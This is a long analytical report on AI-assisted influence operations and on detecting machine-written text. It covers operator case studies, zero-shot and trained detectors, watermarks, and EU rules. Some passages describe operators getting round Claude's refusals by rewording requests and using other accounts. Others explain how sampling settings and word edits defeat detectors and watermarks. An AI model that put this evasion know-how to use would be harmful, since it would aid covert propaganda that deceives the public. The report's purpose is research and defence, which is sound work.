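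Self-hosting seems to have lowered the quality of the network's articles. An "exclusive" about Russian retaliation against Ukraine ended with a model-generated note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Other leaked text shows the operators struggling to get output in JSON, a structured format that lets a program publish articles automatically. Insikt Group thinks that uncensoring may have damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Sokhansanj found only a small effect of this kind. Errors or nonsense made up 3.2% of the modified models' replies and none of the unmodified models' replies. But even a 3% failure rate would put about 30 faulty articles on a site that published 1,000 without an editor. CopyCop's model was probably also very small, and small models make such mistakes even when unmodified.

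### Operations that used ChatGPT and Claude

Many other operators have relied on hosted services. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”*, in its October 2025 threat report, describes accounts in Russia that tried to use its models to generate content aimed at Africa and the UK. The activity looked like the work of a marketing company. OpenAI had exposed the same operation a year earlier, but the operators came back.

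OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reports on two more operations, which the company calls Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark was a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of the centre's published research themselves. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the accounts were mainly used to write reports for superiors, so most of their use of ChatGPT seems to have been office work.

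The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. According to Antoniuk, the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors, draft internal reports and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. The comments attracted little attention, but one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The text that reached the most people was therefore probably a mixture of human and machine writing.

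Two other cases from 2026 show that operations also use chatbots for tasks other than writing their main content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. ChatGPT had not written the institute's website. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles came from elsewhere online, some of them under the wrong author's name. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that accounts in this investigation asked for social-media content, but also for code to automate logins, help formatting spreadsheets, and edits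 to work reports.

Anthropic gives the most detailed account of what operators do with a hosted model. Its September 2026 report covers nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives Anthropic's attribution and Breakout Scale rating for each operation. The scale runs from 1 to 6, where 1 means the content was confined to one community on one platform.

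| Who ran the operation | What they used Claude for | Reach |
|---|---|---:|
| A Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic, linked to Wagner's influence branch | Radio scripts and posts, staff contracts and appraisals, forged government documents | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Original and rewritten articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software to manage about 1,000 fake accounts, voter targeting, rewritten news, false dossiers | 2 |
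| Four accounts supplying Russian state media | Articles in Russian and Spanish, headlines, screen captions, voiceover scripts | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, systems of fake personas, posts based on official bulletins | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh who favoured the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, prompts for images | 3 |
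| A network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Live chats in the name of a real activist, profiles of people in Iran, management of Instagram accounts | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, speeches for others to give at the UN, a front organisation's reports, files on politicians | 3 |

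Mass-produced text was the main product in only three of the nine operations: those of LKM and of the individuals in Bangladesh and Kenya. In the other six, Claude did much of the programming, analysis or office management. The coordinator in the Central African Republic had it recommend which employees to keep and which to fire. Detectors that scan websites and social media won't find planning manuals or staff appraisals, so how much an operation uses AI can be a poor guide to how much machine-written text it publishes.

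On any ordinary reading, confirmed state actors have now been observed conducting significant operations with server-side models. In August 2025, Olejnik wrote that none had yet been observed doing so. Anthropic has high confidence that content from the four Russian accounts went to state-owned and state-funded media, and it matched one output word for word to a post by Sputnik Africa. At least one piece of Claude's work for a Russian state broadcaster went on air. Anthropic also traced three operations to named Iranian institutions and, with high confidence, one to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

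One could still defend a narrow version of the claim, since the attributions come from a company, not a court or government, and most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. But the operation in the Central African Republic would be hard to call insignificant, because it broadcast daily on FM radio and Anthropic considers it directed by the Russian state.

### Why operators accept the risk

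Olejnik was right that using a hosted model can expose an operation, but this risk evidently does little to deter many operators. A ban is a minor setback for them. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the group behind Stop News resumed work after being publicly exposed. Operators in Russia and Iran used VPNs to get around the companies' regional blocks.

Refusals have not stopped these operations either. According to Anthropic, Claude refused to help the coordinator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The coordinator switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude refused some material for the Malaysian campaign, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept pursuing the same goal. The refusals blocked some of the worst requests, but neither operator had to find another model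 to keep working.

Much of what operators ask models to write looks like legitimate work. Journalists also ask for headlines and translations, and marketing firms also ask for batches of posts. The Kenyan operator used the same workflow to advertise retail brands, and LKM was a working advertising agency. Such a company may already pay for a hosted model, and would need a separate system only for its covert clients.

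Operators get better performance in return. LKM's system and CopyCop's did nearly the same job. Both rewrote real news for fake local outlets and asked the model to return each article as JSON. LKM's prompts also set exact character limits and required three or four internal links per article, to raise the sites' position in search results. LKM's system published in about 20 languages, while CopyCop's operators had trouble getting even valid JSON.

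A stronger model matters even more for complex tasks. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts in Persian. The network's shared AI agent kept lists of banned words and approved sources in long-term memory, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. An operator could build such a system around a large open-weight model, but not easily around the 8-billion-parameter model that CopyCop probably used.

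Some operators divide the work among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites a Chinese influence operator as evidence that threat actors may use different models at different stages. Stop News used OpenAI's models together with other companies' video generators. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write image prompts and probably gave them to another company's model, because Claude could not produce the images itself. Anthropic found the campaign in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform. An operator could also plan a campaign with a hosted model and write the most incriminating posts with a local one, leaving the provider with records of the planning but not of those posts.

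### Why the shares are unknown

These cases are not good evidence that most propagandists use closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic can look for suspicious activity among their own customers but cannot see what happens on a private server. Investigators usually learn about self-hosting only when operators make mistakes or somebody leaks documents or seizes a server. In CopyCop's case, they had leaked text, an exposed login page and an operator who gave interviews.

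This selection effect can be very large. Let *H* be the number of hosted operations and *S* the number of self-hosted ones. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that somebody identifies the model behind an operation of each kind. The hosted share of the known cases will then be about

*pH* ÷ (*pH* + *qS*)

Suppose there are 50 operations of each kind, and that investigators identify the model in 40% of the hosted cases and 4% of the self-hosted ones. They would know of 20 hosted operations and 2 self-hosted ones, so 91% of the known cases would be hosted although the true share is half. If 80 of the 100 operations were self-hosted, hosted operations would still make up 71% of the known cases. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

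Providers also miss operations that use their hosted models. Anthropic found the network in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa. Without outside help, a company may not recognise a carefully disguised campaign among millions of ordinary requests. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse.

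The operators who get caught may also be less skilled than the rest. People who discuss their employer with a chatbot, or publish articles with the model's notes still attached, are easier to find. Careful operators could be running models privately, or using hosted ones for requests too ordinary to attract attention.

Even in a well-documented case, investigators may not know how much of the published text came from a model. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to posts and broadcasts by Russian state media, but could not determine how much of those outlets' material had passed through Claude.

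## How detectors read a text, and what the choice of model changes

A detector normally receives only the finished text, so the choice of model matters only if it changes that text or what the people running the detector know about its source. Zero-shot and trained detectors don't need a watermark, which is a pattern that a developer puts into a model's word choices.

### Scoring a text by its predictability

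A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A zero-shot detector passes the text through a scoring model and records the probability of each token, given the ones before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is log *p*(*x*), the log-probability of the whole text *x*. It is negative, and closer to zero for more predictable text.

Some passages are hard to predict whoever writes them, so this number needs a baseline. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a widely used method of the same name that gets the baseline from the scoring model. At each position, the detector keeps the real preceding words and calculates the average log-probability of a next token drawn at random from the model's predictions. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, that average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. The likelier word scores −0.22,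 slightly above the average, and the other scores −1.61, far below it.

The averages for all positions add up to *μ*, the log-probability that resampled text would be expected to get. The variances add up to *σ*². The score is

*d*(*x*) = (log *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

An invented text with log *p* = −210, *μ* = −240 and *σ* = 12 has a score of (−210 + 240) / 12 = 2.5, so its words are much more predictable than words sampled from the model would be. A second text with the same *μ* and *σ* but log *p* = −246 scores −0.5. A detector with a threshold of 2 would flag the first and pass the second. Human writing full of stock phrases could also score 2.5 and be flagged.

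The score also depends on the text's length. If a text is four times as long but otherwise similar, the top of the fraction grows fourfold and *σ* only doubles, so the score doubles. A quarter of the first text would score about 1.25 and would not be flagged. A tweet therefore gives this method much less evidence than an essay from the same model.

An earlier method, DetectGPT, made many altered copies of the text and scored each in full. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the original preceding words, so it needs only one pass, and the paper reports a 340-fold speedup.

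If a program drew every word at random from the scoring model's own probabilities, the text would score about zero on average, because *μ* is the value expected for such a text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that machine text outscores human text on average in the special case where the generator is also the scoring model and nearly always picks the likeliest word. Real chatbots fall between these two cases. They choose likely words more often than the scoring model's probabilities imply, and the detector measures this excess. Tuning and settings can change the excess a great deal.

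Binoculars, another zero-shot method, uses a ratio. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, sets out the calculation. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

log PPL(*x*) = −(1/*N*) × log *p*(*x*), where *N* is the number of tokens

Cross-perplexity is the average surprise when one model makes the predictions and a second, closely related model scores them. It shows how hard the passage is to predict at all. The Binoculars score is

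*B*(*x*) = log PPL(*x*) / log X-PPL(*x*)

and a low score points to a machine. If a passage has a log cross-perplexity of 2.5, a version with a log-perplexity of 2.0 scores 0.80, and a less predictable version with 2.6 scores 1.04.

### What trained detectors learn

David built a detector by training RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it, on equal numbers of human and machine texts. The detector gives each text one number for "human" and one for "machine", and the difference between them is the score. Nobody specifies which features it should use, so it learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, including quirks of the particular models that wrote the machine texts.

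These quirks can be very simple. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech in public datasets and trained an ordinary decision-tree classifier on the counts. The classifier came close to the best published neural detectors on three datasets and beat them on a fourth. The paper calls a model's typical frequencies its fingerprint, and found that Llama models of different sizes had similar ones. The classifier worked as well on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, but missed much more text from a model that was not in its training data.

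*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of over six million machine-written texts from 11 models, shows the same weakness. One detector tested had been trained to detect only GPT-2, a 2019 model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 99.6% of GPT-2's news articles, 69.4% of ChatGPT's and 41.5% of GPT-4's. Subject matter also affected how well some detectors worked. RADAR, another trained detector, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but 0.4% of its film reviews.

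*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) attributes part of the problem to the training method. Some methods adjust a scoring model to assign higher probability to machine-written examples. This teaches the scoring model to imitate the models that wrote the examples, which helps little in detecting text from other models. Fu and colleagues instead trained the detection score directly, towards zero for human texts and towards a fixed positive value for machine texts.

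They tested this on 17 generators, 13 of them closed, and reported AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On newly generated text, their detector reached 0.95, compared with 0.86 for an imitation-based detector with the same training data and scoring model, and 0.78 for untrained Fast-DetectGPT. On human text that a model had rewritten, the figures were 0.92, 0.78 and 0.55. Better training can evidently recover much of what detectors lose on varied generators, although the quirks of the training examples still matter.

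### Reading the generator's probabilities

If investigators know which open-weight model wrote a text, they can use that model as the scoring model. For a closed or unknown generator, they usually have to use a substitute. *Fast-DetectGPT* reported an AUROC of 0.99 when the generator scored its own text and 0.93 with a substitute, but the two figures come from different sets of generators. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 0.99 is an average over five open models and that the method reached 0.91 on GPT-4. Some of the gap may come from GPT-4 itself rather than from the lack of access to its probabilities.

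*Glimpse* shows how to use a closed model for scoring. Some companies' programming interfaces accept a text and return the probability of each token in it, along with the few most likely alternatives at each position. The detector still needs the rest of the distribution to calculate *μ* and *σ*. But the calculation doesn't depend on which tokens the probabilities belong to, so the method can estimate the missing probabilities with a plausible curve. In the simplest version, each further alternative gets a fixed fraction of the probability of the one before it, with the fraction chosen so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

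Bao and colleagues tested this on news, stories and technical answers from five closed models. AUROC averaged 0.95 with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model and 0.91 with GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. The largest gain was on text from Gemini 1.5 Pro, where AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.92. GPT-3.5 did not write those texts, so a scoring model can help even when it isn't the model that wrote the text.

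Newer open models were worse substitutes, scoring well below the much older GPT-Neo. Llama3-8B averaged 0.79, Qwen2.5-7B 0.75 and Phi-2 0.68. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the GPT-Neo version used a second model to supply the expected values and the newer ones did not. Still, a school that replaced its detector's old scoring model with a recent one could make the detector worse.

The method also depends on access that companies can withhold. Many interfaces do not return probabilities for text a user submits, and Bao and colleagues note that their method can't use those models for scoring. The test was fairly small, with 150 human texts in each of the three main sets. A 1% false positive rate across all three would mean four or five human texts wrongly flagged, too few for a precise estimate.

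Open weights are of limited help to a defender, who has to know which model to load. Even with leaked text, investigators of CopyCop could not determine which variant of Llama 3 the network used. If a model has been privately retrained, the defender cannot load it at all.

### Chat models and base models

Developers first train a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then tune most models to answer requests and hold a conversation. *RAID* includes both base and chat versions of three models, so the two types can be compared. The table, which leaves out GPT-2, shows the share of machine text that three detectors caught at a 5% false positive rate. GPTZero and Originality are commercial products.

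| Generator | Weights | Chat-tuned | Binoculars | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | Closed | No | 99.2% | 70.1% | 98.2% |
| ChatGPT | Closed | Yes | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | Yes | 91.9% | 97.1% | 89.9% |
| Cohere | Closed | No | 94.8% | 43.9% | 78.9% |
| Cohere | Closed | Yes | 95.4% | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | No | 62.3% | 28.9% | 71.0% |
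| Mistral 7B | Open | Yes | 91.7% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| MPT-30B | Open | No | 45.2% | 24.8% | 58.1% |
| MPT-30B | Open | Yes | 70.8% | 85.9% | 76.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Open | Yes | 97.6% | 98.5% | 94.7% |

In all three pairs, every detector in the table caught more text from the chat version. The difference was largest for GPTZero, which went from 28.9% to 95.6% on Mistral. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues saw the same weakness in GPTZero on short posts and suspect that it has overfitted to chat models.

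*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) examines one part of this tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The study compared Llama-7B in its base form, after training on example answers, and after RLHF. Both GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT detected the RLHF version's answers more easily. Those answers were also longer and more repetitive. Since Fast-DetectGPT's scores rise with length, some of the effect may come from longer answers rather than a more recognisable style.

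McGovern and colleagues found that chat versions of Llama 2 were easier to detect than the base versions, even though they used parts of speech in proportions slightly closer to human writing. A model can match people's average grammar and still make recognisable choices.

Students nearly always use chat models, because the popular apps provide them. A propagandist with downloaded weights could choose a base model, but couldn't simply tell it what to write. CopyCop's operators instructed their model to rewrite articles in a set format, so it must have had some instruction tuning.

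### Sampling settings

After a model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens or discourage repetition.

Dugan and colleagues ran every model with greedy decoding and with random sampling, and ran the open models with and without a penalty on repeated words. Detectors did better on text from greedy decoding. The repetition penalty reduced the share of machine text they caught by up to 38 percentage points. Some detectors caught every news article by one model but almost none by another model with different settings.

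In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 sampling configurations. The AUROC of some leading detectors fell from 0.99 under the best configuration to 0.01 under the worst, although the model's weights never changed.

An AUROC of 0.01 means that the detector ranked nearly every human text as more machine-like than the machine texts. Its scores still separated the two groups well, but in the opposite direction from what it assumed. A detector that also flagged unusually unpredictable text might have caught the machine texts. Dubois and colleagues also found that the more extreme settings often produced nonsense, which neither a student nor a propagandist could use. Smaller changes that leave the text readable are a more realistic problem, and most test sets don't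 include them.

Someone typing into a chatbot app usually can't change these settings. Developers who pay for access through a programming interface can often change some of them, even for closed models. People who run their own model can change them all. A detector tested at default settings is therefore better suited to catching a student who uses a chatbot app than an operator who has built an automated system, whichever model the operator uses.

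### One detector for each model, or one for all

If trained detectors learn patterns specific to particular models, a school could use a detector trained on text from closed chatbots, and a disinformation researcher could use one trained on text from open models. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* took this idea further and tested a separate detector for each of 21 generators. Twenty were open models, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano.

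The researchers turned each open model into a detector of its own text by adding a final layer that labels tokens and training only that layer. They couldn't do this with GPT-4.1 nano because its weights are closed, so they trained 16 open models to recognise its text and kept the best, Microsoft's Phi-4. The combined system classified a text as human only if none of the 21 detectors flagged it.

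This system caught 98.8% of machine texts but classified only 71.3% of all texts correctly. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 61% of human texts. Each extra detector added another chance of a false alarm. A second system, which used one detector for each of the five open families plus the one for GPT-4.1 nano, reached 80.6% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 38% of human texts. A single Phi-4 detector trained on text from all the generators reached 99.6% accuracy.

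The last figure is per token and the others are per text, so the gap is not exact. All 21 generators appeared in both the training and the test data, so the 99.6% does not show how well the detector would work on text from a new model. But the test is a good reason not to run both a "student" detector and a "propaganda" detector and believe whichever one raises an alarm.

David's results are less encouraging about pooling. He trained a more advanced detector on four OpenAI models and set the threshold to flag 0.1% of human texts. It caught 73% of GPT-4o's text on average. When he added four Claude models to the training data, the average fell to 38%, which he attributes to conflicting signals. But the second average comes from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point and caught 8%, 16% and 90%. That variation is too large to establish that adding Claude caused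 the drop. It does show that, at a very strict threshold, the same detector can catch most of a model's text or very little of it depending on the random starting point of its training.

Fine-tuning the generator also changes what a detector has to recognise. McGovern and colleagues found that it altered a model's fingerprint, but their attempt to remove the fingerprint with RLHF was inconclusive. They tested only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and a larger model might behave differently.

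### When the hosted model changes

Because hosted models change so often, a detector's training text can go out of date without its builders noticing. *WaveDetect* (2026) uses EvoBench, a benchmark that tests detectors on successive versions of the same models. The versions include GPT-4o releases from May, August and November 2024, and one labelled only "latest".

A detector can keep working after a model is updated. *M4* (2023) trained a detector on ChatGPT answers from March 2023, and it still worked on ChatGPT's September answers to the same Reddit questions. Larger changes between generations are harder for detectors to handle. David tested Binoculars on four OpenAI models and four Anthropic models, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. The table shows the share of each model's text that Binoculars caught. David's thesis has no news results for Claude.

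| Generator | Academic | News | Creative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | – | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | – | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | – | 62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | – | 81% |

Binoculars did worst on academic prose, the kind of writing that matters most in coursework. Its AUROC on GPT-4.1's academic text was still 0.93, because it usually ranked machine text above human text. But a few human texts scored as more machine-like than almost everything the model wrote, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them missed almost all the machine text. High AUROC figures, including those in *Glimpse*, are therefore not enough for a teacher to judge whether a detector is usable.

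David trained a separate RoBERTa detector for each model, and these detectors caught 95% to 100% of that model's text at the same false positive rate. So text from the newer models could still be distinguished from human writing, but it no longer stood out on the measure that Binoculars uses.

Those trained detectors also caught less text from newer models. One trained on GPT-3.5's text caught 97% of GPT-3.5's text, 92% of GPT-4o's, 57% of GPT-4.1's and 22% of o4-mini's. A detector trained on o4-mini's text caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. The GPT-3.5 detector probably did not fail for lack of training examples, since it had about 4,000 per type of writing and the o4-mini detector had only 800.

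David concludes that detectors generally transfer better from new models to old ones than the other way round. The Claude results fit this less well, since a detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's text, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Opus's. In both families, detectors generally transferred much better between neighbouring versions, so how far apart two models are seems to predict transfer more reliably than which came first.

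The newest models in the thesis date from April and May 2025, and students in late 2026 use later ones. The texts were also short, with at most 256 tokens for the trained detectors. The exact rates will not carry over to a full-length essay from a current chatbot, but detectors will probably still need retesting after each major model release.

A downloaded model stays the same until its operators change it, which can also help defenders. If investigators obtained enough text from an operation like CopyCop, a detector trained on it could keep working as long as the operators kept the same model and settings. This advantage comes from self-hosting rather than open weights, because the company behind a hosted DeepSeek app can change its model just as OpenAI can.

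### Does open or closed status matter by itself?

Publishing a model's weights does not change the text it generates, so there is no obvious reason why a model being open or closed should by itself affect detection. Testing this would require comparing open and closed models of similar size and tuning, run with identical settings. None of these experiments meets all three conditions.

The averages in *RAID* don't compare open and closed models fairly. They make open models look harder to detect, but about half of the open models' texts were generated with a repetition penalty, which hinders detection, and none of the closed models' texts were. The open group also includes two base models that detectors found difficult. Among the chat models, Llama 2 was nearly as easy to detect as ChatGPT, even though some of its text carried the penalty. Binoculars caught 97.6% of Llama 2's texts and 99.6%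 of ChatGPT's. GPT-4, a closed model, was harder for Binoculars to detect than Llama 2.

The result for MPT's chat version is less clear. Binoculars caught 70.8% of its text overall, but if half of the text was generated with the penalty, the detection rate for the other half could be anywhere from about 42% to 100%. The average therefore can't show whether MPT was harder to detect at ordinary settings. Model size does not explain the pattern either. MPT (30 billion parameters) was harder to detect than Mistral (7 billion), but Llama 2 (70 billion) was easier to detect than both.

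In the experiment with 21 generators, by contrast, a closed model was the easiest to recognise. Phi-4 identified GPT-4.1 nano's text with 94.7% accuracy, while the open models identified their own text with 77.8% to 92.3% accuracy. But each detector had to distinguish its target's text from other models' text as well as from human writing. GPT-4.1 nano may have been easier to recognise because, unlike the open models, it had no closely related models among the 21.

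Detectability varies more within the closed and open groups of models than it does consistently between them. All eight models in David's test are closed, yet Binoculars caught between 0% and 62% of their academic text, depending on the model. A propagandist who runs a chat-tuned Llama at ordinary settings may be about as easy to detect as a student who uses ChatGPT. A propagandist who retrains the model privately may be much harder to detect, but customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can retrain a closed model too.

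## Watermarks and provider records

Zero-shot and trained detectors depend on how a model tends to write. The company that runs a model can create stronger evidence by watermarking the text as the model writes it, or by keeping the model's answers and searching them later. Both methods work for open-weight and closed models, as long as the company rather than the user controls the computer.

### The green-list watermark

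*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that many later ones build on. For each new token, the software that runs the model does the following:

1. It combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before, and uses the result to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction *γ* of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
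3. The software adds a constant, *δ*, to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The lists change at each position, so the text doesn't favour any particular words overall. The watermark has more effect when several words are likely. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green. With *δ* = 2, its chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives one word a probability of 99.9%, it still picks that word 99.3% of the time when the word is red and every alternative is green. Factual statements and code therefore carry a weaker watermark than loose prose.

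Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the test is

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. Suppose *γ* = 0.25 and 45% of a text's tokens are green. With 200 tokens, *G* is 90, chance would produce 50, and *z* is 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5. With 100 tokens, *z* is about 4.6, and with 40 tokens, a typical short post, it is 2.9. For an essay of 2,000 tokens, *z* would be over 20.

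A threshold of *z* > 4 wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A text with 45% green tokens must be more than 75 tokens long to pass this threshold, so the detector would miss the short post. But the low false positive rate matters where machine text is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, a detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flagged 99 human posts. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.3.

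The rate is also easier to trust than an ordinary detector's because the provider doesn't have to guess how students or Twitter users write. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) point out in *OpenStamp* that the expected number of green tokens in unmarked text is known in advance, whether a person or another model wrote the text.

Changing a word also weakens the evidence from the words after it, because each list depends on the preceding words. Suppose the key is combined with the four preceding tokens and an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random. A token still counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are intact, which is true of 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of tokens. The 200-token text's score falls from 6.5 to about 3.9. If the editor replaces 25%, only 24% of the tokens still count and the score falls to about 1.5.

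### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of a green list. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the steps. The software draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, which can include the same token more than once. It then uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1. Candidates compete in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are settled at random. The winners advance to further rounds, each using another key, until one token is left.

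Suppose again that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and that the model draws two candidates for a single round. If "overcast" has a value of 1 and "grey" has a value of 0, the model writes "grey" only when both draws produce it, which happens 25% of the time. The values may be reversed after different preceding words, so neither word becomes more likely overall. A detector with the keys averages the values across the text. The average is about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

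Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was adding the watermark to text in the Gemini app and website. The research team believed this was the first text watermark deployed at scale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The team compared user ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses and found no significant difference.

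Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the open-source version on two open-weight models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. It lowered the correctness of one model's code by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but the detector did little better than chance on code. The detector is therefore of little use on programming assignments, even if a watermarked model wrote all of the code.

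### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text years before it did. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal article reporting that the company had debated a watermark for about two years and that one had been ready for about a year. One person told the paper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

Willison (2024) quotes the same article on a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*.

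OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had put images and audio first. According to Nemecek and colleagues' summary, OpenAI objected to watermarking text because the watermark was easy to remove and even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at ChatGPT's scale. It also objected that more of the burden would fall on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI help with writing.

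False positives are less of a concern for watermarks than for ordinary detectors, because a provider can set a very strict threshold and still catch most unedited essays. The objection that watermarks can be removed is stronger, and OpenAI's later tests support it.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, while older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

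*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) explains that Article 50(2) limits its requirements according to technical feasibility, cost, the type of content and the state of the art, so the law doesn't demand a perfect watermark. *Watermarking* adds that no strong text watermark can survive someone who keeps adapting the text to remove it. Article 50(2) also exempts tools that only help with standard editing.

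A voluntary Code of Practice, with about 190 signatories, sets out how companies can comply. Its marking rules don't cover text under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University. Nearly every tweet is shorter than that, so a campaign that posts only short comments could fall outside the rules even if it used a signatory's chatbot.

Article 50(4) separately requires anyone who publishes AI text to disclose that a machine generated it, if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Usercentrics notes an exemption for text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. Covert propagandists are unlikely to comply with the requirement.

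The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover Article 50. A company that offers a chatbot built on Llama therefore has the same duty as OpenAI. It is less clear how the duty applies to a developer who publishes only weights, because Article 50 regulates AI systems and a file of weights is only one part of a system.

China has had comparable rules since September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated text in many settings and hidden labels in file metadata. A student can delete a visible label, and copying the text into another document removes the metadata. The rules encourage watermarks in the content itself but do not require them. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

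### Who marks text in late 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all announced text watermarks, but the coverage differs a great deal.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. Its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models by early December 2026, including some released long before the law applied. The watermark covers Claude's apps, its programming interface and its cloud partners. It applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to limit it by region, according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

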